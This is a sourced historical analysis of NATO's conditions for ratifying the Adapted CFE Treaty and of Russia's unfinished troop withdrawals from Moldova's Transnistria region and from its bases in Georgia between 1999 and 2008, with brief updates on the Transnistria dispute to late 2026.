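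The foreign ministers went further in Florence on 24 May 2000. They said Russia had to bring its flank forces within the limits "if entry into force is to be possible", while NATO would only "look for early and effective implementation" of the promised withdrawals from Moldova and Georgia. This suggests that NATO required Russia to meet the limits but only expected it to carry out the withdrawals, which is how Kühn reads the passage. But the ministers also added to the main condition that compliance with the treaty's levels had to be "consistent with the commitments contained in the CFE Final Act". Those commitments could have included the withdrawals, but Russia had also repeated its flank promise in the Final Act, so the phrase could have referred to that promise alone.

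The ministers removed most of the doubt on 15 December 2000. They again required compliance with the limits and consistency with the Final Act commitments, and in the next paragraph asked for "no less timely and effective fulfillment" of the commitments on Georgia and Moldova. They named the coming deadlines for Georgia and complained that Russia had made little progress in Moldova. NATO also claimed to have made its position clear "ever since Istanbul". This was not quite true, since neither communiqué of December 1999 had made the Final Act commitments part of the condition.

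The new George W. Bush administration took the same position. Dunay records that in June 2001 the State Department tied ratification to verifiable compliance with the limits, consistent with the Final Act and the Istanbul Summit Declaration. Citing the declaration extended the condition to Russia's promise to remove all its forces from Moldova, not only its heavy weapons.

By May 2002, Russia appeared to have met the flank limits. In Reykjavik that month, NATO's foreign ministers repeated that ratification also depended on the Final Act commitments and urged a swift resolution of the "outstanding issues", including those on Georgia and Moldova.

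In the *Prague Summit Declaration* of 21 November 2002, NATO's leaders welcomed the "significant results" of Russia's reductions on the flank and asked for no more there. They declared that fulfilling the "outstanding Istanbul commitments on Georgia and Moldova" would "create the conditions" for ratification.

### Did NATO change its conditions?

Russia complained that it had met NATO's condition on the flank limits and that NATO had then set another. Five days after the Prague declaration, the Russian delegation in Vienna accused NATO of an "artificial linkage" between ratification and promises that had nothing to do with the treaty. In January 2003 a foreign ministry spokesman said that some allies, having run out of arguments about Chechnya, "did their best to forget about the flank levels altogether" and put forward a new condition. This complaint about fair dealing was separate from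 Russia's wider case against linkage, which rests on the legal status of the promises.

Kühn largely agrees. He contrasts the Prague declaration with Clinton's 1999 statement and describes Washington's requirements as steadily growing. His best evidence comes from the German government. Its disarmament report of April 2002 said that "some States" insisted on these Istanbul obligations, which it described as not relevant to the CFE Treaty. A year later, the government said that NATO's members in general insisted on them. The 2002 report suggests that Germany, an important ally, did not regard the withdrawals as a settled condition early that year, even though its foreign minister had agreed to the December 2000 communiqué.

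The Russian military seems to have expected ratification to follow. According to Interfax's *Russia fulfils obligations under adapted CFE treaty* (2002), Major General Sergei Burutin said in January 2002 that Russia had met the precondition and that nothing now prevented NATO from ratifying. Besides the flank limits, his list of fulfilled obligations included removing Russian weapons from Moldova, reducing those in Georgia and disbanding two Georgian bases. This weakens the later claim that such promises had no bearing on the treaty, because ten months before Prague a Russian general was citing them as reasons for NATO to ratify it.

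An allied leader also appears to have tied ratification to the withdrawals from the start. On the day of the signing, the Italian prime minister, Massimo D'Alema, told reporters that ratification "by everyone and not just by the United States" depended on Russia honouring its commitments "to withdraw these forces". PBS NewsHour's *54 Countries Adopt New Security Charter* (1999) identifies them as the forces in Georgia and Moldova. The report is a little unreliable on the details, since it gives Russia one year to withdraw from both countries, which is not what Russia had promised for either. D'Alema also could not speak for the alliance, and two weeks later Italy joined a NATO communiqué that made only the treaty's limits a condition. Still, his remark shows that the linkage was public before Russia had removed any tanks from Chechnya.

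The dates count more heavily against Russia's version. The second condition appeared in ambiguous form in May 2000 and quite clearly that December, when Russia still had some 650 armoured vehicles too many on the flank. If NATO had invented it because Russia had met the first condition, it should not have appeared until 2002. Kühn treats Prague as the turning point and passes over the communiqué of December 2000. That text better supports the view that NATO widened its condition during 2000 and then, in 2002, dropped the part Russia had met, leaving a part of which Russia had had about two years' notice.

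NATO's acceptance of the reductions also suggests that it was not looking for a pretext. The allies already had one in Chechnya, where Russia had allowed no inspections, and they could have kept demanding access for as long as the war lasted. They dropped that argument in July 2002, although they gave up less than they might have because they had another reason not to ratify by then.

The charge that NATO changed its conditions is sound if judged by what Clinton and NATO's ministers said in November and December 1999. Someone who read only those statements would have expected the allies to begin ratifying in the summer of 2002. The statements may have been this narrow because the flank breach was the only one that existed at the time, while the deadlines for Georgia and Moldova were all at least a year away. But the allies could have said in December 1999, as D'Alema had, that they expected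 Russia to keep its promises on Georgia and Moldova before they ratified. Instead they welcomed the promises, which gave Russia a grievance it could document from NATO's own communiqués.

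## Moldova: a withdrawal that began and stopped

By the end of 2002, NATO's remaining condition for ratification concerned only Moldova and Georgia. The Russian forces in Moldova were in Transnistria, a strip of land along the river Dniester that broke away as the Soviet Union collapsed. Moldova's government in Chișinău has not controlled the region since a short war in 1992. No UN member recognises Transnistria as a state, but it has its own armed forces and a government in Tiraspol.

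Russia took over the Soviet 14th Army in Moldova and promised in 1992 to withdraw it. Neukirch (2004), in *The OSCE Mission to Moldova*, records that the force shrank from 9,250 soldiers to 2,600 by 1999, but that many heavy weapons and around 40,000 tonnes of ammunition remained. Dunay gives similar figures of about 2,500 troops and 42,000 tonnes. The main depot, in the village of Cobasna near the Ukrainian border, holds munitions left over from the Soviet withdrawal from Eastern Europe.

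Russia had repeatedly put off leaving. William Hill, who headed the OSCE's mission in Moldova, noted in the introduction to *The 1999 OSCE Istanbul Summit Decisions on Moldova and Georgia* (2002) that the Istanbul summit set specific deadlines for the first time: the end of 2001 for treaty-limited equipment and the end of 2002 for all forces. Russia had wanted until 2005, according to Dunay, and foreign diplomats negotiated an earlier date just before the summit.

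### The fund and the first deadline

Moldova asked other OSCE states to help pay for the withdrawal. In early 2000 the United States offered 30 million dollars, provided that the authorities in Tiraspol cooperated, and the OSCE set up a voluntary fund. The money went unused for more than a year. Dunay blames the OSCE states for failing to settle the financial arrangements and Russia for using their delay as a pretext. Neukirch, who worked for the OSCE mission, writes that the money was held back because there was no sign of progress. Both may be right, since Russia and the donors could each wait for the other to act. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Backpedals on Russian Troop Withdrawal* reports that no Russian soldiers, weapons or ammunition had left eight months after the summit.

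At the end of May 2001, Hill and Russia's deputy defence minister, Vladimir Isakov, signed an agreement on how the OSCE would finance and monitor the destruction of Russian weapons. In June, Russia and the OSCE reached another agreement with Transnistria. Russian units soon destroyed ten tanks, and later more equipment.

Tiraspol resisted despite the agreement. Its prosecutors investigated the Russian commander, protesters besieged the OSCE's office, and officials sometimes refused to let OSCE staff into the region. Even so, Russia had removed or destroyed all its treaty-limited equipment by 14 November 2001, nearly seven weeks early. Neukirch attributes this mainly to Moscow's willingness to keep the first part of its promise and to pressure Tiraspol.

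Dunay noticed that Russia tended to act shortly before international meetings. Three trainloads of equipment left on the eve of the Istanbul summit, and another left in time for a meeting of OSCE foreign ministers in November 2000. The 2001 agreement on the fund came just before a CFE Treaty review conference. The timing suggests that Russia cared about public criticism, though it does not show that Russia was acting to secure ratification.

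### What the treaty did not count

The CFE Treaty's caps did not cover soldiers, trucks or ammunition, which made up most of what Russia still had in Transnistria after November 2001. In October 2002 OSCE inspectors examined a train at Cobasna with pallets of rockets for the Uragan, a multiple rocket launcher that would itself have counted as artillery under the treaty. A train that left in December carried 77 military trucks, according to the OSCE (2002).

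Completing the withdrawal would therefore not have changed the numbers that the Adapted Treaty was meant to limit. Dunay wrote that Russia had "de-CFE-ized" the Moldovan dispute, so that only the principle of host-state consent still connected it to the treaty. Dunay also accused Russia of violating that principle as the Adapted Treaty expressed it. But the clause Dunay quotes applies to treaty-limited equipment, so a garrison with only rifles and trucks would not have breached it.

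The one exception was Transnistria's own forces, which had tanks and other heavy weapons that no party to the treaty declared. In 2006 NATO's members and Moldova still considered these weapons an open issue, and Russia refused to discuss them, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *NATO and GUAM Countries Hold Firm at CFE Treaty Review Conference*.

### Porto changes the promise

Russia removed its ammunition much more slowly. Dunay counted six ammunition trains by December 2002, while the OSCE mission counted four trains in all, two of them carrying ammunition. At either rate, Russia would have needed decades to empty the depots, and it was about to miss the deadline for withdrawing all its forces.

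The OSCE's foreign ministers revised that deadline when they met in Porto on 6 and 7 December 2002. In their statement on Moldova, they welcomed Russia's "commitment" to finish the withdrawal as soon as it could and its "intention" to finish by the end of 2003, "provided necessary conditions are in place". Russia had committed itself to a date in 1999, but in Porto the date was only an intention, and the ministers did not define the conditions.

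Moldova accepted the text but attached its own interpretation. It declared that the phrase "refers solely to eventual technical arrangements" and could not apply to political circumstances. It added that everyone who negotiated the statement had agreed on this. A few days later it complained to the OSCE that some delegations had used unprecedented methods to obtain its consent.

Neukirch explains that the wording came mainly from talks between the United States and Russia, and that Moldova had not agreed to it. Russia sent its foreign minister to Porto, while most Western governments sent more junior officials. In the Wilson Center's *Putin on Moldova*, Hill recalls that the United States did much to overcome Moldova's objections to the extra year.

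The American position in Porto is hard to reconcile with NATO's policy. Just over two weeks earlier, at the Prague summit, NATO's leaders had made ratification conditional on "swift fulfilment" of the Istanbul commitments. In Porto, NATO's nineteen members had the Prague paragraph read into the record while agreeing to a statement that made one of those commitments easier to postpone. They never explained whether Russia now had to meet the original commitment or the weaker one.

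According to Dunay, Russia first tried to avoid any deadline and then asked for the end of 2005. It got neither, but it could now cite "necessary conditions" for any delay. In January 2003 the Russian foreign ministry repeated its intention to finish that year "given necessary conditions, as was fixed in the Porto documents". Later that year Russia cited a new customs agreement between Moldova and Ukraine, which stopped goods with Transnistrian customs seals from crossing Ukraine. This was a technical obstacle, which even Moldova's interpretation of the phrase would have allowed for.

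Russia had demanded a political settlement as a condition of withdrawal well before Porto. In early 2000, the Jamestown Foundation's *OSCE Challenged by Moscow and Tiraspol in Moldova* reported that Russia had returned, within months of the Istanbul summit, to its old policy of "synchronization", under which it would withdraw only as the conflict was settled. By the treaty's review conference in 2006, Russia wanted all the parties to accept this. It proposed a decision stating that the unfulfilled Istanbul commitments had no direct relevance to the treaty and depended "on the progress of conflict settlement". Russian delegates also argued that the troops were needed as peacekeepers and to guard the ammunition.

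NATO wanted Russian troops to leave Moldova, as Russia had promised in Istanbul without mentioning a settlement in Transnistria. Russia made their departure depend on a settlement. Dunay thought it unreasonable to make the Adapted Treaty wait for a final settlement, given that Moscow was not solely to blame for the conflict. His objection to such a condition is fair, but NATO had not set one.

### Why the trains ran in 2003

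In March 2003 the Transnistrian parliament suddenly recommended letting Russia withdraw its equipment and ammunition. By the end of June, Russia had removed 35 per cent of it. Neukirch gives two reasons for the parliament's change of position. On 27 February the European Union had banned 17 Transnistrian leaders from entering its territory, and the United States soon did the same. The leaders feared that the EU would freeze their bank accounts next. Then, in early March, the Russian gas company Gazprom offered to cancel 100 million dollars of Transnistria's debt as compensation for the equipment.

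Interfax's *Convoy with Russian weapons, hardware leaves Trans-Dnestr region* reports that Isakov and Transnistria's leader, Igor Smirnov, signed a protocol for the same sum. Under it, Russia would take 50 million dollars off the principal of a 600-million-dollar gas debt and another 50 million off the penalties.

By mid-June Transnistria still had not received the debt relief, and it stopped the trains for a month. They started again, but late in the year a source told Interfax that it was "senseless" to load more until Tiraspol got its money (*Russian ammo withdrawal from Transdnestria may halt until 2004*). In December Russian sources said that 40 trains had left that year and about 50 more were needed (StrategyPage, *Balkans*, 2003). Including the few that left in 2001 and 2002, the total was about 45.

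The Transnistrian leaders had good reasons to obstruct the withdrawal. They regarded the arsenal as their share of the Soviet inheritance. They could sell the ammunition, or use it themselves because their forces still had old Soviet weapons. While it remained at Cobasna, they could demand something in return for letting each train leave. In 2002 they wanted Russia to acknowledge their "economic sovereignty", which the United States called entirely unacceptable.

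NATO's refusal to ratify gave Transnistria's leaders no reason to change course. They were not party to the CFE Treaty, had made no promises in Istanbul, and lost nothing if the new caps never took effect. They might even have been worse off under the Adapted Treaty, which would have strengthened Moldova's legal case against foreign forces. The visa bans and the offer of debt relief worked better because they affected the leaders directly.

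But Tiraspol's resistance does not fully excuse Russia. Transnistria depended on Russian gas and troops, and Moscow had shown in 2001 that it could get its way there when it wanted to. The ministers in Porto evidently had this in mind when they blamed the delay only "in part" on the Transnistrian authorities.

Russia's interest in the withdrawal also declined as the trains left. According to Neukirch, it first removed the equipment and ammunition that its army could still use. Much of the rest was obsolete, and Russia would have had to store or destroy it at its own expense. The OSCE fund would pay to transport the ammunition to Russia or to destroy it in Transnistria, but its donors had not agreed to pay for destruction in Russia. Tiraspol blocked destruction in Transnistria. Interfax's *OSCE delivers second batch of equipment for ammo scrapping to Moldova* reported in June 2002 that Moscow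 and Tiraspol were both holding up machinery the OSCE had bought to destroy the ammunition.

Even if all the ammunition had been removed, some Russian soldiers would have stayed as peacekeepers. By mid-2003 Russia had 1,288 troops in Transnistria, of whom 500 to 600 at a time served in a joint peacekeeping force with Moldovan and Transnistrian soldiers. Neukirch thought it reckless to leave peacekeeping to the two sides in the conflict, so a complete Russian withdrawal required a replacement force. Western governments later made several proposals for one.

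### The Kozak Memorandum

In 2003 Russia came close to getting the settlement it wanted. In February Moldova's president, Vladimir Voronin, proposed that Moldova become a federation with Transnistria as a member, and Smirnov agreed. Russia, Ukraine and the OSCE, the official mediators, began drafting a plan together. In August Dmitry Kozak, deputy head of President Putin's administration, arrived to negotiate a separate plan.

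Hill, who was again head of the OSCE mission and took part in the official talks, learned of Kozak's work from the Moldovans and Transnistrians. He proposed combining the two efforts. Kozak replied that the Moldovans wanted to keep them separate, but Voronin told Hill that it was the Russians who wanted this. Hill never found out which of them was telling the truth.

In mid-November Kozak showed Hill his draft, which both Chișinău and Tiraspol had by then accepted, and asked for the OSCE's support. The OSCE decided neither to support nor oppose the plan. On 24 November its chairman, the Dutch foreign minister Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, told Voronin that member states had serious reservations. According to the OSCE (2003), they objected that the plan did not divide powers clearly between the central and regional governments, that it gave Transnistria an effective veto in the new senate until at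 least 2015, and that it lacked satisfactory international guarantees.

The first draft Hill saw did not deal with the troops. Four days later, and two days before the planned signing, he received a version with three new articles on security. One would have allowed Russian troops to stay until 2020, 18 years past the Istanbul deadline, this time with Moldova's consent.

Early on the morning of the signing, Voronin telephoned Putin and withdrew. By then Western governments had told him they objected to the new articles, and large crowds in Moldova were protesting against the plan. Two years later, Voronin said that a few hours before the ceremony he had found a new page providing for a Russian base for 20 years, which would have violated Moldova's constitution. His account, reported in UPI's *Russian base quest too much for Moldova* (2005), differs from Hill's on the length of the stay and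 on when the change appeared, but both men say the provision on troops arrived late.

Russian leaders blamed the West. Foreign minister Igor Ivanov told the OSCE a week later that pressure from "certain states and organizations" had prevented the signing, and in 2020 Putin still complained that the West had blocked a deal under which Russian troops would have left. Hill accepts that a real chance was lost and that Western governments made mistakes, but he thinks Russia caused much of the trouble itself by negotiating separately and leaving no time to discuss the final text. Voronin has played down the influence of Western pressure.

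Relations between Moldova and Russia soured quickly. Urse notes in *Solving Transnistria* that Moscow punished Moldova politically and economically. A year later, Moldova complained to the OSCE of a "foreign military occupation" of part of its territory. The Jamestown Foundation called this Moldova's strongest international statement yet.

### After the last train

The last ammunition train left Cobasna on 25 March 2004, four months after the memorandum failed, according to IPN's *Another 20,000 tonnes of Soviet munitions need to be removed from Moldova*. The memorandum's failure did not stop the trains at once, and Tiraspol had already been holding them up over the gas debt. But the failure probably helps explain why the trains never resumed. Russia wanted a settlement before it withdrew, and after November 2003 none was in sight.

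About 20,000 tonnes had gone by then, and roughly the same amount remained. The OSCE has had little chance to check these amounts. RFE/RL's *OSCE Visits Russian Military Depot In Transdniester* (2006) reported that OSCE ambassadors visited Cobasna in November 2006, their first access since the last train. IPN quotes an OSCE adviser as saying that the mission had no access to the depots after that year. Neukirch, who later headed the mission, told Moldova's state news agency that some of the ammunition was too dangerous to move and would have to be destroyed on the spot (Moldpres, *Some ammunition at Cobasna depot from Transnistrian region to be destroyed*).

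The Russian troops are also still there. Hill put their number at about 1,500 shortly after December 2020, slightly more than Neukirch had counted in 2003. In November 2026, Lenta.ru's *Оценены перспективы вывода российских войск из Приднестровья* still gave an estimate of about 20,000 tonnes for the Cobasna depot. A Moldovan journalist told the Russian news site that a withdrawal would leave the depot unguarded, and that an explosion there would affect both Ukraine and the Moldovan side of the Dniester.

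Moldova wants the troops out and the region demilitarised, according to Moldpres' *Chisinau maintains position on withdrawal of Russian troops*. President Maia Sandu calls their illegal presence the greatest obstacle to a peaceful settlement, Moldpres' *Chișinău authorities seek peaceful solution to Transnistrian conflict* reports. This reverses the order Russia has insisted on since 2000, with the settlement first. Sandu also rejects the idea that the troops give Russia a say over Moldova's application to join the European Union. She said in June 2026 that this decision is made "in Brussels, not in Moscow", according to Pro TV's *Trupele ruse din regiunea transnistreană, impediment pentru aderarea la UE?*.

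At a meeting in Slovenia that ended on 1 December 2026, sixteen states in a south-east European defence forum called for an unconditional Russian withdrawal from Transnistria. The forum's declaration had never mentioned Moldova before, according to *Moldova apare pentru prima dată în declarația privind retragerea necondiționată* (Popa, 2026).

Russian officials have given two different answers to Moldova's demands that Russian troops leave. In June 2026 a deputy foreign minister, Mikhail Galuzin, dismissed the demands as absurd, groundless and provocative (Lenta.ru, *В МИД тремя словами описали призывы Кишинева вывести части ВС России*, 2026). The same day, Russia's ambassador to Moldova said that the peacekeepers could leave if the "5+2" talks decided they should (Belogrudov, *Посол России в Молдавии назвал условия для вывода российских миротворцев из ПМР*, 2026). Those talks bring together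 Moldova, Transnistria, Russia, Ukraine and the OSCE, with the European Union and the United States as observers. Transnistria would therefore have a say in the decision, as would Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. In September a deputy head of Transnistria's government said that it would not allow anyone to dismantle the peacekeeping arrangement (Ilyukhin, *Президент Молдавии сочла "незаконным" присутствие войск РФ в Приднестровье*, 2026).

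On 13 November 2026 the German newspaper Bild published what it described as Russia's proposals for a new European order. Lenta.ru summarised the proposals with some scepticism. Under these, Russia would withdraw its troops from Transnistria, and Moldova would become a federation, as in Kozak's plan. Transnistria and Gagauzia, an autonomous region in the south, would have special status and could hold referendums on independence if Moldova joined the European Union. Anatoly Dirun, a political scientist and former member of Transnistria's parliament, told Lenta.ru that the troops could leave only after settlements in both Ukraine and Transnistria.

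## Georgia: three bases closed and one kept

Russia never finished withdrawing from Moldova, but it gave up three of its four bases in Georgia. One was Vaziani, just outside the capital, Tbilisi. The other two were near the Turkish border, at Batumi, a Black Sea port, and Akhalkalaki, a town in the mainly Armenian south. The fourth base, Gudauta, is in Abkhazia, a coastal region that broke away from Georgia in a war in 1992–1993. After that defeat, most Georgians came to see Russia as an aggressor. *An End to Russian Military Bases in Georgia?* (Kakachia, 2008) notes that Georgia and many Western observers believe Gudauta gave the Abkhaz side its main military support.

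### The first deadlines

Russian forces did not start leaving Georgia until August 2000, but Russia met the deadline for reducing its equipment at the end of that year. The starting figures below are Boese's, and those for withdrawal and destruction come from Dunay:

| | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 141 | 481 | 166 |
| Withdrawn | 35 | 313 | 27 |
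| Destroyed | 24 | 90 | 2 |
| Left, by subtraction | 82 | 78 | 137 |
| Limit promised in 1999 | 153 | 241 | 140 |

Russia removed 163 more armoured vehicles than it had to. Later estimates of the equipment left in Georgia are higher. In 2005, *Deal Reached in Georgia, Russia Dispute* in Arms Control Today put it at about 80 tanks, 200 armoured vehicles and 140 artillery pieces, still within the limits. Felgenhauer (2007), in *Russian Solders Leave South Georgia, Others Deployed in the North*, quotes Russian newspaper figures for 2004 that add up to 170 heavy guns. That would have exceeded the artillery limit unless some were too small to count under the treaty.

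Russia returned Vaziani to Georgia by 1 July 2001, as it had promised. The dispute from then on was about the other three bases.

### Pressure on Georgia

Russia and Georgia were supposed to agree during 2000 on how long Russia could stay at the Batumi and Akhalkalaki bases. They did not, and Russia argued that it could keep negotiating "in good faith" without a time limit. It wanted at least another decade there and hundreds of millions of dollars for relocating its troops, according to Kakachia.

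Early in 2001 Russia began to require visas from Georgians, many of whom worked in Russia and sent home earnings that mattered to the Georgian economy. At about the same time it suspended energy deliveries, mainly of gas. Dunay thought Russia was most probably trying to make Georgia consent to a continued Russian presence. The US Senate had foreseen such pressure in 1997, when it insisted that a host state's agreement be free from coercion. The Adapted Treaty required only that a host state's consent be explicit and in force.

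Russia also complained that Chechen fighters were sheltering and getting supplies in Georgia, particularly in the Pankisi Gorge, a valley near the Chechen border. In May 2002, *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and President Vladimir V. Putin* (Bush and Putin 2002) expressed hope for an end to the "presence of terrorists" in Georgia and included a promise to work with its government while upholding Georgian sovereignty. The United States was also training and equipping Georgian troops, and it intended to continue regardless of relations between Georgia and Russia.

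Dunay considered this American interest the main difference between Georgia and Moldova. He called Georgia the key to the Adapted Treaty's entry into force. He also thought it "already clear to all" that Russia did not intend to leave, but by the end of 2007 Russia had left Batumi and Akhalkalaki.

In November 2003 protests forced out Georgia's president, Eduard Shevardnadze, and Mikheil Saakashvili won the election that followed. He wanted to take Georgia into NATO and regain the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. In 2004 he restored Tbilisi's control over Adjara, the region around Batumi, which had largely run its own affairs.

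### The agreements of 2005 and 2006

Saakashvili's government treated the two bases as a test of Russian goodwill, according to Devdariani (2005), a Georgian analyst. On 10 March 2005 the Georgian parliament adopted a resolution that set a deadline of 15 May for an agreement. It called on the government to force the Russian troops out by the end of the year if the talks failed. The resolution was not binding (*Georgia*, a news report from that April).

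On 25 April the two foreign ministers informally agreed on a withdrawal by the end of 2007, but the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, refused to carry out the deal. Saakashvili then stayed away from the Victory Day celebrations in Moscow on 9 May. On 15 May Georgia stopped issuing visas to Russian servicemen. The Russian General Staff asked for $300 million to cover the cost of leaving.

Western governments supported the withdrawal but disliked the confrontation. Devdariani reports that they strongly urged Georgia not to embarrass Putin again, and that President George W. Bush disappointed Georgians when he visited Tbilisi that month by advising them to keep talking. The Arms Control Association reports that Bush did raise the bases with Putin.

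On 23 May Putin told journalists that the bases did not matter for Russia's security, attributing this view to the General Staff rather than himself. The Georgian news site Civil.ge reported that he regretted that Georgia did not want Russian troops but said it would be worse to obstruct its sovereign right "at any price". A week later the two countries' foreign ministers signed a joint declaration that Russia would leave both bases by the end of 2008.

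The full agreement followed on 31 March 2006. Civil.ge's *Agreement between the Russian Federation and Georgia on Terms and Rules* reproduces its text. Russia agreed to remove its heavy equipment from Akhalkalaki by the end of 2006 and close the base by 1 October 2007, or by the end of that year if the weather delayed it. It would leave Batumi during 2008. Until then, it could not replace or replenish weapons at either base. The two governments applied the agreement provisionally from the day they signed it, so the withdrawal did not have to wait for the Russian parliament.

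Georgia made concessions in return. According to Civil.ge, Defence Minister Irakli Okruashvili admitted that Russia did not need three years to leave. Georgia also signed a second agreement that let Russia send troops and supplies across Georgian territory to the Russian base at Gyumri in Armenia, and accepted a plan for a joint antiterrorist centre that would use some of the Batumi base's staff and buildings. The two governments never created the centre, which opposition politicians had feared would let Russian special services stay in Georgia.

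The withdrawal went ahead despite a collapse in relations between Russia and Georgia. Russia banned Georgian wine four days before the signing, officially for health reasons. *GEORGIA-RUSSIA* (2006), a confidential cable from the US Embassy in Moscow, reported that all observers considered the ban political. That September Georgia arrested four Russian officers as spies, and Russia cut transport and postal links and deported hundreds of Georgians. Even so, the Duma approved the base agreement on 6 October, according to Kakachia's *End of Russian military bases in Georgia*.

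Russia handed over Akhalkalaki on 27 June 2007, three months ahead of the October date, and Batumi on 13 November, more than a year ahead of its final deadline. Many people around Akhalkalaki were sorry to see the Russians go. The base had employed 1,000 to 1,500 local people, and the local Armenians saw it as protection against Turkey. Some protested, and the government offered to buy their potatoes for the Georgian army. But unlike the leaders of Transnistria, they had no armed forces or territory of their own, so they could not hold up the withdrawal trains.

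### Why Russia agreed to leave

NATO's refusal to ratify the Adapted Treaty gave Russia one reason to withdraw from Georgia. Russia wanted the treaty in force so that the Baltic states could accept limits under it. Its interest in ratification grew when they joined NATO in 2004, about a year before Russia agreed to withdraw. NATO's June 2004 summit communiqué repeated its condition for ratification and urged Russia and Georgia to resume talks, according to Civil.ge's *NATO Urges Russia to Implement 1999 Commitments for Troop Withdrawal*.

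In the preamble to their 2006 agreement, Russia and Georgia cite their 1999 joint statement as "an integral part" of the CFE Final Act. Russia then tried to use the agreement to get the adapted treaty ratified. When NATO's Secretary General visited Moscow that October, Russian officials argued that Russia had met all its 1999 obligations by signing the agreement. Putin signed the law approving it during the visit. Yet Russia also called the withdrawal a purely bilateral matter, as Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Moscow Presses for CFE Treaty Ratification in Run-Up to NATO and OSCE* observed.

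Russia hoped to be rewarded for leaving, but this evidence does not show that it left for that reason. Kakachia gives a different explanation. Once Tbilisi controlled Adjara, both bases were deep inside government-controlled territory, where Georgia could isolate or even blockade them. They had also lost their military value. The Soviet Union had built up forces there to face Turkey, and by 2004 the two bases together had about 4,600 personnel. Felgenhauer called them a "serious strategic liability". In a war over Abkhazia or South Ossetia, Georgian forces could have overrun them, captured the officers and taken the weapons. Most of the soldiers were local men on contract who would probably have put up little resistance.

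Putin's remark about the General Staff supports this view, though Russian leaders had a motive to play down the value of bases they were about to give up. The General Staff had also been in no hurry to leave, and was still asking for 300 million dollars in May 2005.

The comparison with Moldova is stronger evidence that ratification was not Russia's main aim. NATO required Russia to withdraw from both countries, but no ammunition train left Transnistria after March 2004. Russia gave up the bases where the Georgian government could make trouble for its troops, and it kept soldiers at Gudauta and in Transnistria, where friendly separatists controlled the territory. It also completed the withdrawal from Batumi after announcing that it would suspend the original treaty, when it could no longer have expected early ratification.

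Georgia's stronger local position best explains why Russia left Batumi and Akhalkalaki. The two countries negotiated the terms, and Georgia gave Russia time to withdraw and a supply route to Armenia, where most of the equipment went. The link to ratification probably made the decision easier for Moscow, and it kept Western governments interested in the bases. The link may have mattered more in 2000 and 2001, when Russia removed equipment limited by the treaty from Gudauta and Transnistria even though separatists controlled both places.

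### Gudauta

Under the 1999 joint statement, Russia was to disband and withdraw the Gudauta base by 1 July 2001. In the weeks around the deadline, Abkhaz civilians blocked the road so that troops and weapons could not leave, and Georgia suggested scrapping the heavy weapons instead, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The Russian defence ministry complained that it had not had time to build the troops housing in Russia. Russia also refused to let British inspectors into the base.

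Russian troops had served in Abkhazia since 1994 as peacekeepers for the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), an association of former Soviet republics. Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow keeps one foot at Gudauta* reported that in late October 600 Russian soldiers were still at the Gudauta base, which Russia was reclassifying as a peacekeeping facility. Soon afterwards Russia announced that it had removed the last of the base's own personnel and property, and that the peacekeepers would use some of the installations (Interfax's *Russian military wraps up withdrawal from Gudauta*).

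Russia's position had some basis in the text. In *Joint Statement of the Russian Federation and Georgia* (1999), the two governments agreed to settle by July 2001 how to use the buildings and infrastructure left at Vaziani and Gudauta, and they mentioned joint use as a possibility. The promise therefore allowed Russia to keep using some buildings if Georgia agreed, but Russia stayed without Georgia's agreement.

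The peacekeeping argument was weaker. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia's Retention of Gudauta Base* pointed out in 2006 that the 1994 armistice terms confined the peacekeepers to within 12 kilometres of the ceasefire line, and that Gudauta was more than 100 kilometres from this zone. By Russia's figures, about 400 Russians lived at the base, half of them serving soldiers and the rest retired personnel and dependants. The base also had transport and combat helicopters. If any were attack helicopters, Russia still had treaty-limited equipment there.

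An inspection could have established what was at Gudauta. In June 2002 Russia invited four OSCE experts, who toured the base for two hours. According to OSCE (2002), they told their hosts beforehand that they were there to prepare for later inspections, not to conduct one. Four years later the Russian foreign ministry still said the experts had found the base withdrawn, though it conceded that they had lacked a mandate to confirm the closure (Civil.ge's *Moscow Comments on Gudauta Base in Abkhazia*).

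In July 2003 a Russian spokesman said that Gudauta had not been open to routine CFE inspections since it closed. Russia would not object to an inspection under another part of the treaty's rules, but Georgia would then have the duties of the inspected state (Interfax's *Russia not against inspection of Gudauta military base in Abkhazia*). Those duties included keeping the inspectors safe, which Georgia could not do in Abkhazia. Russia offered to protect them only at the facilities its peacekeepers used.

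The two sides came close to a compromise in March 2004. Interfax's *Georgia may allow peacekeepers to use facilities of former Russian base* reported that a Georgian official had offered to discuss letting the peacekeepers use some facilities if Russia accepted three inspections a year. Germany, which wanted the Adapted Treaty in force, tried to arrange an observation mission, and Russia and Georgia endorsed international monitoring in their 2005 declaration. But Russia wanted a single, limited visit that would close the matter, while Georgia wanted repeated access, the removal of all Russian personnel and equipment, and a legal transfer of the base. Georgia accepted that it could not physically take over a site in Abkhazia. When Russia's representative in the talks died in early 2006, Moscow did not replace him for months. In May it announced it was ready to receive the German-led group.

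After Russia handed over Batumi in November 2007, Gudauta was the only one of the four bases still in dispute. Georgia's foreign ministry said that month that the base was "still functioning" and that Russia had therefore not met all its obligations (RIA Novosti, *Georgia says Russia failed to fulfill military pullout obligation*, 2007). The few hundred soldiers there made little difference to the military balance in Europe, but they mattered to NATO's condition for ratification because the alliance required Russia to fulfil all its 1999 promises and Georgia had not consented to their presence.

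Russia could probably have removed this obstacle with little effort by admitting inspectors regularly and negotiating over the buildings, as Georgia had offered in 2004. But that would have meant recognising Georgia's authority over a base in Abkhazia, and it would have reduced Russia's freedom to use the base and the nearby Bombora airfield as the conflict worsened. In November 2007 Georgia accused Russia of moving five tanks, seven howitzers and four multiple rocket launchers into Ochamchire, another district of Abkhazia. Russian and Abkhaz officers denied it. Felgenhauer warned that month that Russia might act more aggressively in Abkhazia and South Ossetia now that its vulnerable southern bases had closed.

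### The war of 2008

Russia and Georgia went to war in August 2008, nine months after the last train left Batumi. Russian troops fought in South Ossetia and Abkhazia and advanced into the rest of Georgia. The European Union mediated a ceasefire on 12 August, but Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov argued that its terms set no deadline for Russian forces to leave (Jamestown Foundation's *Russian troops in Georgia*). Later that month Russia recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states.

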